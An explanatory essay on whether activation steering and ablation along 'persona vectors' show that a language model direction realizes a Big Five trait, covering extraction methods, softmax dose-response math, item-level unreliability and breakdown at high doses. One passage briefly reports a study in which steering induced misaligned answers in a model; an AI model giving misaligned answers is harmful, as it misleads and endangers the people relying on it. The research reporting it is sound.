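# Do Steering and Ablation Show That a Direction in a Language Model Realizes a Personality Trait?

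## What is a trait direction, and what would it mean for one to realize a trait?

A trait direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers extract so that moving along it goes with more or less of a named personality trait, such as extraversion. Papers also call it a persona vector or a trait vector. Researchers can add a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model runs, which they call steering, or remove it from the activations, which they call ablation. Then they give the model a personality questionnaire and see whether the scores move. A change in scores may mean that the researchers have found the model's extraversion and changed it, but it could also have other causes.

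### Items, keys and ratings

In a personality questionnaire, respondents rate how well each of a list of short statements, called items, describes them. The usual scheme is the Big Five, which describes personality by extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and openness. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of items, offers a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with ten items for each trait. Two of the extraversion items are "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot". Respondents rate each item from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Experimenters who test language models often relabel the scale to run from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

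The item "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with it lowers the extraversion score. Under the IPIP scoring rule, a rating of x on such an item earns 6 − x points, so a 5 earns 1 point and a 1 earns 5. Half of the ten extraversion items are reverse-keyed, and the total score runs from 10 to 50. IPIP recommends alternating the two kinds of item because the mixture encourages people to attend to what each item means. With language models, the mixture can also expose a bias toward certain answers.

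A language model writes its rating as a token, meaning a word, a piece of a word or a digit. Before each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. An experimenter can let the model write an answer, or can compute the average rating from the probabilities of the five digits, 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 5·p(5). *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses answer-token probabilities to measure its outcomes, which avoids the noise of sampling. Either way, anything that makes the digit 5 more probable raises the rating.

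### The residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a residual stream, a vector at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes a result, and adds it back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

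No single coordinate of the stream has a special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. That is one reason to look for directions instead of individual coordinates. Information in the stream persists until a later layer deletes it. If an experimenter adds a vector at layer 15, the later layers receive the sum of that vector and whatever the model had computed, with nothing to mark which part was added. Some of the added vector may also reach the unembedding directly and change the scores of particular tokens without involving anything like a trait.

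### How researchers extract a direction

Work on trait directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) states as the idea that linear patterns inside the model represent traits. If so, the simplest way to find a trait's pattern is to collect activations with the trait and without it, and subtract the second from the first.

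Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the recipe that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 under the name of persona vectors. It begins with the name of a trait and a sentence describing it. From these a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, with one prompt in each pair eliciting the trait and the other suppressing it. The model under study then answers a set of questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers record the residual stream at a chosen layer, average it over the tokens of each response, and subtract one group mean from the other:

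v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations of responses that show the trait and h⁻ for those that do not.

Among later papers, *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait and keeps a response only if a judge model scores it at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence. It intervenes at a layer about halfway up the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies the recipe to 53 traits, including extraversion, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 240, and *PERSONA* (2026) applies it to the Big Five. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, instead of averaging over the response.

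*SYNC* (2026) explains that subtraction works because it cancels whatever the paired responses have in common. Suppose a model answers "How should I spend Saturday?" once under an instruction to be outgoing and once under an instruction to be reserved. Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes what both reflect, such as the English language, the topic of weekends and the format of advice, and leaves whatever differs systematically. That difference presumably includes sociability, but it might also include exclamation marks, longer answers, words like "friends", and a general readiness to say yes. Kocielnik and colleagues raise the worry that contrastive extraction in general may capture features that merely vary alongside the intended one. Averaging over more pairs does not help, because it preserves any difference that is present in every pair.

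Regression offers another route. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had the model Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item questionnaire in the character of 406 fictional people, from Tony Soprano to Logan Roy. Each character thereby received five trait scores and a written self-description. The researchers then gave the model each description along with ten ordinary questions, recorded its activations, and averaged the activations of all characters with the same score s on a trait. Finally they fitted

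s = w·a + b + error

where a is the averaged activation, b a constant, and w the trait direction. This uses the whole range of scores where the contrastive recipe uses only two poles.

The vectors v and w can point in different directions. The difference in means runs from the average reserved response to the average outgoing one. Regression finds the direction that best predicts the score, so it gives little weight to any axis along which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, even if the two poles also differ along that axis. A good detector of a trait can therefore be a poor guide to how activations differ between outgoing and reserved responses. The scores in this design also come from the model's own questionnaire answers, so the regression direction is already tied to self-description.

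Some researchers train a vector for its effects instead of deriving it from activations. *SYNC* describes a method that freezes the model's weights and trains only the steering vector, until the model prefers responses that show the trait when the vector is added and opposite responses when it is subtracted. Because the vector is trained to change outputs, its success at changing them is weaker evidence about what the model already represented. Researchers can also derive a direction from the model's own behavior. For some of their directions, Kocielnik and colleagues contrasted the model's bolder decisions in a gambling task with its more cautious ones, without using any description of a risk-taking person.

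### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Steering replaces the activation h by

h + αv

where the coefficient α sets the dose. A positive α pushes toward the trait and a negative α away from it. Zeng and colleagues add the vector at one layer on every forward pass, that is, each time the model computes a token. Frising and Balcells add it at the final token of the input, across all layers. Coefficients from different papers are not comparable as they stand. With the raw difference in means, α = 1 moves the activation by the full distance between the two group averages. Kocielnik and colleagues instead shrink each direction to length one and then scale it by the standard deviation of activations along it, so that their α = 1 means one standard deviation.

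Ablation uses the unit vector r = v/‖v‖, which has the same direction as v and length one. The product r·h measures how far the activation extends along that direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h − r(r·h)

The dot product of r with the result is r·h − (r·r)(r·h), which is zero because r·r = 1. The part of h perpendicular to r does not change.

An invented three-dimensional example illustrates both operations on the item "Am the life of the party". Let the trait direction be v = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let the activation while the model reads the item be h = (2, 1, 4). The extent of h along the direction is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2.

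- Steering with α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 3, 4). The extent along r rises from 2 to 4.5. The later layers work from the new vector, and perhaps the average rating climbs from 3.1 to 4.0.
- Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6, 4). The extent along r is now 0, and the third coordinate has not changed. The rating may fall, or it may stay at 3.1 if nothing downstream was using the direction.

Ablation here does the same thing as steering with α = −0.4. But steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation shifts each one by whatever amount brings its component along r to zero. If h's component had been −2, ablation would have raised it. Ablating an extraversion direction therefore removes the differences along r between inputs, which is not the same as making the model introverted. Researchers can ablate one direction or several, at one layer or all of them, to answer somewhat different questions.

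The two operations also test different claims. Adding a direction can show that the addition is enough to produce a behaviour. If removing the direction weakens the behaviour when it arises naturally, the model was relying on something along that direction. For this reason, Jalal-Kamali (2026) runs both operations on the same behaviour in *From Behavior to Mechanism*.

### What a valid test requires

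Psychologists have argued for decades over what makes a questionnaire a measure of a trait. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives an answer that fits intervention experiments particularly well. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it causally produce variation in the test's outcomes. Borsboom and colleagues thought the validity theory of their day put too much weight on correlation. Height and weight correlate strongly among people, for example, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. They concluded that validation should study how the attribute affects the scores. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) builds a newer concept of validity on the same causal idea.

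Several authors have applied the two conditions to AI. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) adopts them as its definition and stresses that existence alone is not enough. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) illustrates how the existence condition might fail. A model can endorse "I worry about the future", but anxiety in people presupposes a persistent self and the experience of time, which nobody has established for language models.

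Correlations inside a model cannot show whether the causal condition is met. Suppose that across many character descriptions, activations with a larger r·h go with higher extraversion totals. The description may be causing both. It mentions a love of parties, the model carries that over into its rating, and r·h rises as a by-product that no later layer uses. Steering keeps the prompt the same and changes only the activations, so if the rating changes, the change in activations caused it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it is the kind of process-level evidence that the causal theory requires.

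It still falls short of the causal condition, which concerns variation in the attribute. The experimenter varies α, and concluding that the condition is met requires the disputed assumption that adding αv changes the model's extraversion and that the rating changes because of this. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) makes the general point that an effect can be specific to a direction without the direction being the behaviour's unique mechanistic representation.

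Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that the causal theory suits language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess an attribute rather than show patterns of behaviour that resemble it. To the reply that research on models' internal mechanisms could find the attribute, Freiesleben answers that such research has mostly isolated narrow things, such as a particular place or addition. Freiesleben proposes defining an attribute by its relations to other attributes and to observable results instead. The paper is about capabilities such as reasoning, but the objection applies at least as well to extraversion. A defender of the causal theory can accept the burden of proof and treat steering experiments as an attempt to meet it.

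Steering also differs from human questionnaires because it changes processes inside one model, while human extraversion scores describe differences between people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that in measurement models of such differences the trait acts as a cause between people, and that this relation does not carry over to an individual without an explicit account of the processes inside that individual. Weinberger, to whom Borsboom (2015) replies, objects that the modern theory of causation does not allow causes confined to differences between people. Even if steering succeeded completely, it would not show whether two different models score differently because they differ in the state that steering changed.

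### Three accounts of the same result

Suppose a steering experiment succeeds: as α goes up, so does the extraversion score. At least three causal chains could produce that.

If a direction realizes extraversion, adding its vector to the model produces a state that plays the role of extraversion, and that state leads to outgoing self-ratings and outgoing conduct. To play that role, the state must do inside the model what the trait is supposed to do in a person. It must make sociable behaviour more likely across many situations and shape the answers to questions about that behaviour.

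The added vector could produce a **self-description state**, a representation along the lines of "I am an outgoing person", which leads the model to rate itself as outgoing. In this case the model processes the meaning of the questionnaire items, and its answers are consistent with one another. But the state affects only what the model says about itself, much as an actor could fill in a questionnaire as a character and then behave as usual.

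In **response-token bias**, adding the vector raises the scores of tokens such as "5" or "agree", which raises the ratings regardless of the item's content. A direction could acquire this property if the outgoing responses used to extract it were also the more affirmative ones.

The accounts make different predictions for a positive dose and for ablation. The table shows raw ratings, before the scores on reverse-keyed items are flipped.

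| Account | "Am the life of the party" | "Don't talk a lot" (reverse-keyed) | Conduct | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait realization | Rises | Falls | Becomes more outgoing | Outgoing and reserved personas differ less in both ratings and conduct |
| Self-description state | Rises | Falls | Does not change | Personas differ less in ratings only |
| Response-token bias | Rises | Rises | Does not change, unless the task uses the same answer tokens | All ratings shift alike, whatever the item says |

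Reverse-keyed items separate response-token bias from the other two accounts, but they can't distinguish a trait from a self-description, since both predict coherent answers. Telling those two apart requires looking at the model's behavior, such as how many questions it asks its conversation partner, or whether it plans a free evening around company when nobody has mentioned extraversion. The ablation column assumes that the researchers have first induced the personas by prompting, so that there is some natural variation to remove, and that the model holds no second copy of the state elsewhere.

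More than one account can be true of the same vector. Since v contains everything that differed between the two sets of responses, it may be the sum of a trait part, a self-description part and a token part, and α scales all of them at once. Steering could then produce real changes in conduct along with a token bias that inflates the ratings.

If intervening on a direction doesn't change a model's behavior, the result is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. Kocielnik and colleagues list three explanations for the gaps that earlier work found between models' self-reports and their behavior. Self-reports and behavior may draw on different internal representations. They may share one representation that the model reads out differently when it rates itself and when it acts. Or the questionnaire and the task may not have put the model into comparable states. Only the first explanation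 cleanly fits the self-description account. If the second is right, the shared representation exists but only weakly affects behavior in the chosen task. A null result on one task is therefore some evidence against trait realization, but falls well short of refuting it.

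## What does a steady rise and levelling-off of questionnaire scores show?

Suppose an experimenter raises α step by step, and the extraversion score climbs smoothly and then flattens near the top of the scale. Almost any push that favours higher ratings produces a curve of this shape, because of how a language model converts its internal scores into probabilities. Trait realization, a self-description state and response-token bias all predict it, so the curve's resemblance to a dose-response curve from medicine does not show that the experimenter is turning up a trait.

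### Deriving the curve

Researchers call the model's scores for the possible next tokens logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Let z(h) be the vector of logits that results from the activation h. If an experimenter adds αv to the activation and α is small, the logits change by about

z(h + αv) − z(h) ≈ αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. Doubling α doubles the change. This is true of any vector v, including a random one, as long as α is small enough.

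For a questionnaire, only the logits of the digits 1 to 5 matter. Suppose the push adds t·k to the logit of rating k, so that the 1 gains t and the 5 gains 5t, with t proportional to α. If the model gave rating k the probability p₀(k) before steering, it now gives it

p(k) = p₀(k)·e^(tk) / Σⱼ p₀(j)·e^(tj)

Write E for the expected rating, Σ k·p(k). Differentiating p(k) with respect to t gives p(k)·(k − E), and therefore

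dE/dt = Σ k·(k − E)·p(k) = Σ k²·p(k) − E² = Var(k)

The slope of the curve equals the variance of the rating. A variance cannot be negative, so the expected rating never falls as t increases. As the probability concentrates on 5, the variance shrinks toward zero and the curve flattens. The table shows this for a model that initially gives each rating a probability of 0.2.

| t | Probability of a 4 | Probability of a 5 | Expected rating | Variance (slope) | Log-odds of 5 against 1 |
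|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 3.91 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 4.45 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 4.84 | 0.18 | 8 |

The expected rating rises steadily and levels off, though the calculation doesn't involve extraversion. The amount added to each logit doesn't need to be proportional to the rating k. If the vector adds t·g(k) to the logit of each rating k, the slope of the expected rating with respect to t is the covariance of k and g(k), which is never negative if g never decreases from one rating to the next. A vector that raises only the logit of "5" therefore also makes the expected rating rise and level off.

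A real trait would also produce its curve through the softmax. If an internal state of extraversion makes high ratings of "Am the life of the party" more likely, the expected rating of that item rises and levels off in the same way. The accounts differ on why the logits change, but the softmax determines most of the curve's shape when they change.

### Why log-odds show more than average ratings

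The log-odds of 5 against 1 are the logarithm of p(5)/p(1). In the example they equal 4t, so they keep growing at a constant rate while the expected rating levels off. Between t = 2 and t = 4, the expected rating rises only from 4.84 to 4.98, but the log-odds double from 8 to 16. A plot of the expected rating alone could therefore make it look as if steering had stopped working.

The same problem affects comparisons between items. Suppose the unsteered model rates an item 5 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. The variance of its rating is 0.09, so the push from the example at first moves its average about 22 times more slowly than it would if all five ratings started out equally likely. A ranking of items or traits by how far their averages move therefore partly reflects where they started. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and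 colleagues (2024) measure steering by the logit of the trait-matching answer minus the logit of the other answer. They expect this difference to be closer to linear in the activations than a probability is, because it leaves out the softmax.

A high baseline would leave scores little room to rise, which might explain some lopsided results. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) steered three models along eight dimensions from Jung's theory of personality, and the scores fell much further than they rose. No score climbed more than 10.8 points above its baseline, although the best dimensions on two of the models spanned roughly half the scale. A high baseline wouldn't explain why the score for introverted intuition on Llama 3.1 8B failed to rise steadily and instead peaked at a negative coefficient.

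If the log-odds also level off, the ceiling of the rating scale is not the reason. Transformers normalize the residual stream before using it, which limits the effective size of any activation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as α grows without limit, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. A plateau in log-odds may therefore mean that the questionnaire item no longer affects the answer.

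### The theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive the S-shaped curve mathematically, using a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. They steer it with a difference in means, which multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. M is the token's average log-probability in contexts that express the concept minus its average in the contrasting contexts. The formula is the same as in the rating example, with αM in place of tk.

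Their Theorem 3.6 gives the average change in the probability of the tokens belonging to a concept C:

Δp = (1/2|C|)·[tanh((ν(α) + r)/2) − r′]

Here |C| is the number of tokens in the concept, ν(α) stretches or compresses the dose axis depending on the context, and r and r′ are constants for that context. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. It appears because tanh(x/2) is a rescaled logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. The theorem guarantees a rise at every dose for the concept the experimenter steers toward.

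In this model a concept is a set of tokens, such as the lower-case letters in a toy vocabulary. The authors acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since abstract concepts rarely correspond to a list of words. But the simplification is relevant to trait realization because it shows that a word list is enough to generate the curve. A second theorem shows that the probabilities of most individual tokens rise, peak and then fall as α increases, like the probability of a 4 in the table.

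The predictions matched results from eleven real language models. The researchers sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The concept's frequency followed an S-shaped curve. They report consistent behaviour across their twelve concepts, which include joy, evil, mathematics and coding. If steering toward mathematics gives the same kind of curve as steering toward joy, the curve is not specific to personality.

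A rival interpretation gives the internal state a larger role. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes how strongly the model believes that it should act as a certain persona. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements that fit, for instance, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They varied both the size m of the steering vector and the number N of example answers in the prompt, and fitted

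log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−δ)

where a, b, γ and δ are constants that they estimate from the data. Steering thus shifts the log-odds by a constant amount per unit of dose. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data that the researchers had held out.

Half of the statements for each persona called for a "No", so a uniform push toward "Yes" could not have produced these averages. But the good fit does not establish that a belief about a persona changed. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task without personas, in which the model classified the sentiment of financial news with the labels swapped. An equation that is linear in log-odds describes anything that adds a constant to a difference of logits, whether or not one calls the result a belief.

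### Steering along regression directions

Frising and Balcells tested graded steering on statements from a Big Five questionnaire. They steered Llama 3.3 70B with the directions they had fitted to the trait scores of 406 fictional characters. They varied α only between −0.4 and 0.4 because the model produced gibberish beyond that range.

They gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to pick the five that best fitted its persona. Five of the ten overlapped with the questionnaire used to derive the directions, and the other five came from a longer inventory. With the best vector, the share of extraverted choices rose monotonically from one extreme to the other as α increased. The rise came in steps at unevenly spaced values of α, as one would expect, because with five choices the share can change only by fifths, and only when one statement overtakes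 another.

Unlike with ratings, the model never expresses agreement on a scale in this format, so a push toward "5" or "agree" could not have produced the result. The model must have distinguished extraverted statements from introverted ones in some way. It could still have done so through a self-description state, particularly since the directions came from questionnaire answers.

The result also depended on how the researchers had computed the direction:

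- Regression on activations averaged over the input prompt gave the reliable, monotonic shift.
- Regression on activations averaged over the generated answer gave a more gradual but less reliable one.
- Regression on the last token of the prompt never fully reversed the model's preference. The shares levelled off at about 0.6 and 0.4.
- The directions along which activations varied most, computed without using the trait scores, had no systematic effect.

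In the last-token result, scores levelled off at 0.6 even though the scale ran to 1, so a plateau does not always mean that scores have reached the top of the scale. Some statements never changed places at any steering strength at which the model still worked.

When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no observable effect at any value of α, and the model kept choosing the statements that fitted the description. If the direction carried the state through which such a description works, one might expect a negative α to counteract the description at least partly. But under Bigelow and colleagues' equation, a detailed description may move the log-odds so far that even the strongest tolerable steering cannot bring them back to zero, and the model's forced choice changes only when they cross zero. In their experiments, long prompts kept behaviour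 near its ceiling at every steering strength. Measuring the log-odds of the statements would show whether the direction had lost its influence or the description had outweighed it.

Frising and Balcells saw little change when they steered open-ended text. They asked questions such as what the primary colours are and how the model would calm a dissatisfied customer, and judged the answers by reading them. A question about primary colours leaves little room to be outgoing, and they acknowledge that personality might show only subtly in such answers. Seeing so little change is therefore weak evidence against trait realization, but it means their clear result is limited to self-description.

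Other vectors do affect open-ended text. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 13 models toward and away from each of the Big Five traits and asked them what they would do in short scenarios. They tested ten evenly spaced doses, from zero to the dose with the strongest effect, and fitted a straight line to each of the 130 resulting curves. The line explained at least 75% of the variance in 96% of the curves, and at least 85% in 89%. They conclude that steering gives nearly linear control.

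These numbers are easier to reach than they sound. A straight line fitted to ten evenly spaced points of the invented rating curve, from t = 0 to t = 2, explains about 90% of the variance, even though the curve plainly flattens. The researchers also ended each sweep at the strongest dose, which left out any later decline like the one Bas and Novak (2025) found at higher coefficients in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. Of the curves for traits that Blas and colleagues were not trying to change, 56% also met the 75% standard. They found no clear pattern across layers or injection settings on the questionnaire, so they ran the dose analysis only on the scenarios.

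### What an average curve can hide

If steering raises the scores of seven extraversion items by 0.8 points each and lowers the other three by 0.5 each, the average rises by 0.41, and a plot of the average alone would look like a modest success. An average can also hide sudden jumps in the items. If ten items each jump from 1 to 5 at a different dose, their average rises almost smoothly, in ten small steps.

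Tan and colleagues examined individual items in 40 datasets, mostly statements that a language model had written to test a persona or behaviour. They steered two chat models at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line to the logit difference, and called its slope *steerability*. Within every behaviour, the slope varied widely from item to item. Some items, including almost half of those in several datasets, had negative slopes, so steering moved them the wrong way. In some datasets, the items formed two separate clusters, so the average slope described neither. Part of the variation depended on which letter or word stood for the trait's answer, even though the researchers had balanced these when they extracted the vectors.

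Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same at a single steering strength. They steered Llama 2 7B on 36 of these datasets and compared seven ways of prompting the model to extract the steering vectors. All seven shifted the average in the intended direction, but about a third of all items moved the other way. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that ordinary steering strengths fail on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 shifted almost all of these, but often made the completions incoherent or off-topic.

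The item-level results are evidence about whether a direction realizes a trait. A trait that causes the answers to a questionnaire should shift all of its items in the direction of their keys, though not all equally. A vector that combines several unrelated effects need not do this. If steering makes a model endorse "Am the life of the party" and "Start conversations" but also "Am quiet around strangers", the total score may rise without any increase in extraversion. A few items that move the wrong way might reflect a badly estimated direction, but when half of them do, it is hard to argue that the direction carries the trait. The proportions in these datasets need not hold for a validated Big Five questionnaire, which is a reason to publish the curve of every item.

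### Does better separation predict better steering?

It would help to know in advance which directions will steer reliably. Researchers disagree about whether this can be predicted from how well a direction separates the activations of responses that show the trait from those of responses that don't.

Bas and Novak extracted vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including Big Five traits, acting like a pirate and using capital letters. They compared the difference between the positive and negative examples with the average trait score a judge model gave the steered answers. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero (−0.045, p = 0.756).

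Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. They measured separation by a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The ratio divides the squared distance between the two group averages by the sum of the variances of the activations within each group. It correlated with steerability at between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model, and the correlation persisted when they controlled for the dataset or for the layer. Braun and colleagues had already found that better-separated datasets were easier to steer and had fewer items that moved the wrong way.

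The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the studies measured different things. Bas and Novak did not divide the difference between the groups' averages by the spread within each group. Two groups whose averages are 10 units apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 20, while groups 2 units apart hardly overlap if the standard deviation is 0.5. Their paper also describes the measure inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. They judged success by the trait score under steering rather than by how much it changed, so an ineffective vector could score well on a behaviour the model already showed. Bhattarai and Alhanai used the slope of the logit difference, which isolates the change. Their evidence is stronger on which vectors will shift multiple-choice answers, but they did not test open-ended text.

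Even a perfect predictor of steerability would not show what the vector represents. Bhattarai and Alhanai's explanation favours a real concept. In artificial data with a known true direction, vectors with a higher signal-to-noise ratio pointed closer to that direction (rank correlation 0.91). But the true direction in that simulation was the difference they had built between the two groups. In a language model, the groups might differ most clearly in their answer words, so the vector might represent those words rather than the trait.

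Blas and colleagues found an example of this when they recorded activations in two ways, first while the model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it, and then while it produced the statement as its own self-description. A linear classifier separated trait from opposite perfectly in every case with the yes-or-no activations, but in only 0.6% of cases with the statement activations. They attribute the perfect separation to the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Yet when they compared six types of vector on the open-ended scenarios, the difference-in-means vector from the yes-or-no activations had the strongest effect in only 1.2% of comparisons, against 89.5% for the one from the statements. On the questionnaire, the gap was much narrower, with 28.6% for the yes-or-no vector and 47.3% for the statement vector. Clean separation can evidently come from the answer format, and a vector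 built from such activations does relatively better on a test that uses the same format.

### What several doses add to one

If a single dose raises a score, the rise might be due to noise, such as the randomness of sampled answers or an unlucky choice of prompt wording. If the scores at seven doses were in random order, the chance that they would be in perfectly ascending order is 1 in 5,040. A graded curve is therefore good evidence that the intervention affects the answers. *Don't Ask* (2026) provides modest evidence of this kind for numerical self-ratings. Steering at a negative, a zero and a positive dose changed the ratings significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

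The argument rules out noise in the answers, but the vector could still have raised the scores by chance. The logits move by about αJv for any v, so even a random direction should give a smooth curve at small doses, and that curve will slope upward about half the time. A slope much steeper than those of random directions of the same size would distinguish a trait direction.

Testing several doses can also show what changed between two conditions. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in models that work as agents with tools. Previous work had expressed the difference as the ratio of the two effects at one dose. In Llama 3.1 8B this ratio ran from 0.067 to 1.108 depending on the dose, so the model could appear to respond much more weakly as an agent than in chat, or slightly more strongly. The full curves showed that the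 model reached the midpoint of its response at a dose of 5.85 as an agent and 4.84 in chat. A questionnaire study that compares two traits or two models at a single α has the same problem, because its result may depend on the α chosen.

A steady rise does not mean that the scores are accurate, either. *FATE-5* (2026), which tests methods for setting a model's Big Five profile, reports the correlation between the intended trait level and the questionnaire score separately from the size of the error. A method that moved the score in a straight line from 48 to 52 while the target went from 0 to 100 would have a perfect correlation, but it would be almost useless because its errors would be large for most targets.

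Testing more doses along the same direction cannot distinguish the three accounts, since each predicts a curve that rises and levels off. A vector that makes the digit 5 more probable would produce such a curve, and so would one that makes the model more outgoing. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to vary the direction, the wording and keying of the items, or the task.

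## What does incoherence at high steering strength show?

A model steered strongly enough stops giving sensible answers, as Llama 3.3 70B did when Frising and Balcells set α too high. Steering along any direction eventually causes this, whether or not the direction carries a trait, so incoherence alone favours none of the three accounts. But it limits how much of a dose-response curve can count as evidence, and it can distort the part that looks usable.

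### Why large doses break the model

The layers after the injection point learned to process the activations that occurred in training. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that these activations lie on or near a small region of the space, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from that region. Weak steering keeps the activation close to the region, but strong steering moves it somewhere that training never covered, where there is no reason to expect a sensible result. Xu and colleagues did not map the region, but they found that curves derived from these assumptions closely fit how two models responded to steering.

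The linear approximation αJv for the change in the logits also fails at high steering strength, because the terms it leaves out grow with α² and higher powers. Increasing α tenfold multiplies the predicted change by 10 but the α² term by 100.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering does some damage even in a simplified model whose logits are exactly linear in α. They measure damage by cross-entropy (CE), which is higher the worse a model predicts real text. For small doses it rises by

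ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²

where V measures how unevenly the vector affects the tokens that the model would normally produce. The formula has no term in α itself. Near zero, the intended shift in log-odds therefore grows in proportion to the dose, while the damage grows with its square. If α = 1 raised the cross-entropy by 0.01, α = 5 would raise it by about 0.25 for a shift five times as large. This is why a useful range of doses can exist at all. At very large doses the damage levels off, since the output then depends only on the vector. At α = 200, a joy vector gave high probability to "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

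The direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares two interventions that lengthened the activation by similar factors (1.57 and 1.50) and turned it by the same angle. One made the model write filler about business strategy, and the other made it write placeholder text. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also concludes that direction matters, because a model kept working with an autonomy vector at α = 3 but broke down with a deference vector at the same coefficient. This evidence is weaker because the deference vector was 2.7 times as long and so moved the activations 2.7 times as far.

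### Ceiling, reversal and breakdown

As steering strength increases, the trait score can stop rising because it has reached the top of the scale, because trait expression has reversed, or because the model no longer gives usable answers. The average rating may be similar in all three cases, but two other quantities distinguish them.

| What ends the rise | Log-odds of 5 against 1 | Total probability of the digits 1 to 5 |
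|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the scale | Keep rising | Stays high |
| Reversal of the trait score | Fall | Stays high |
| Loss of coherent output | May rise, fall or level off | Falls |

Xu and colleagues make this separation for pairs of answers, one expressing the concept (A⁺) and one expressing its opposite (A⁻). They define

preference = log P(A⁺) − log P(A⁻)

utility = log[u/(1 − u)], with u = P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)

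Preference measures how much more likely the model is to give one of the two answers than the other, and utility measures how likely it is to give either. In the experiments, preference rose linearly at small doses, then leveled off. Utility was highest near a dose of zero and declined on both sides.

On a questionnaire, the equivalent of u is the total probability of the five digits. Suppose a strongly steered model gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.008, and 4 and 1 a probability of 0.001 each, with the remaining 0.99 on words such as "party". An experimenter who rescales the digits' probabilities to add up to one will report an expected rating of 4.5, although the model would answer with a digit only 1% of the time.

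With open-ended answers, the trait score can be low at both ends of the dose range, for different reasons. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B at α = 1 were coherent enough to count, but only one was misaligned. The misalignment measure was low again at the strongest doses because the text had degenerated. A decline in performance doesn't always end in breakdown, though. In the 35B model, a vector for eagerness to use tools worsened performance at intermediate doses, but at high doses the model showed a new, stable pattern of behaviour.

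### The inverted U

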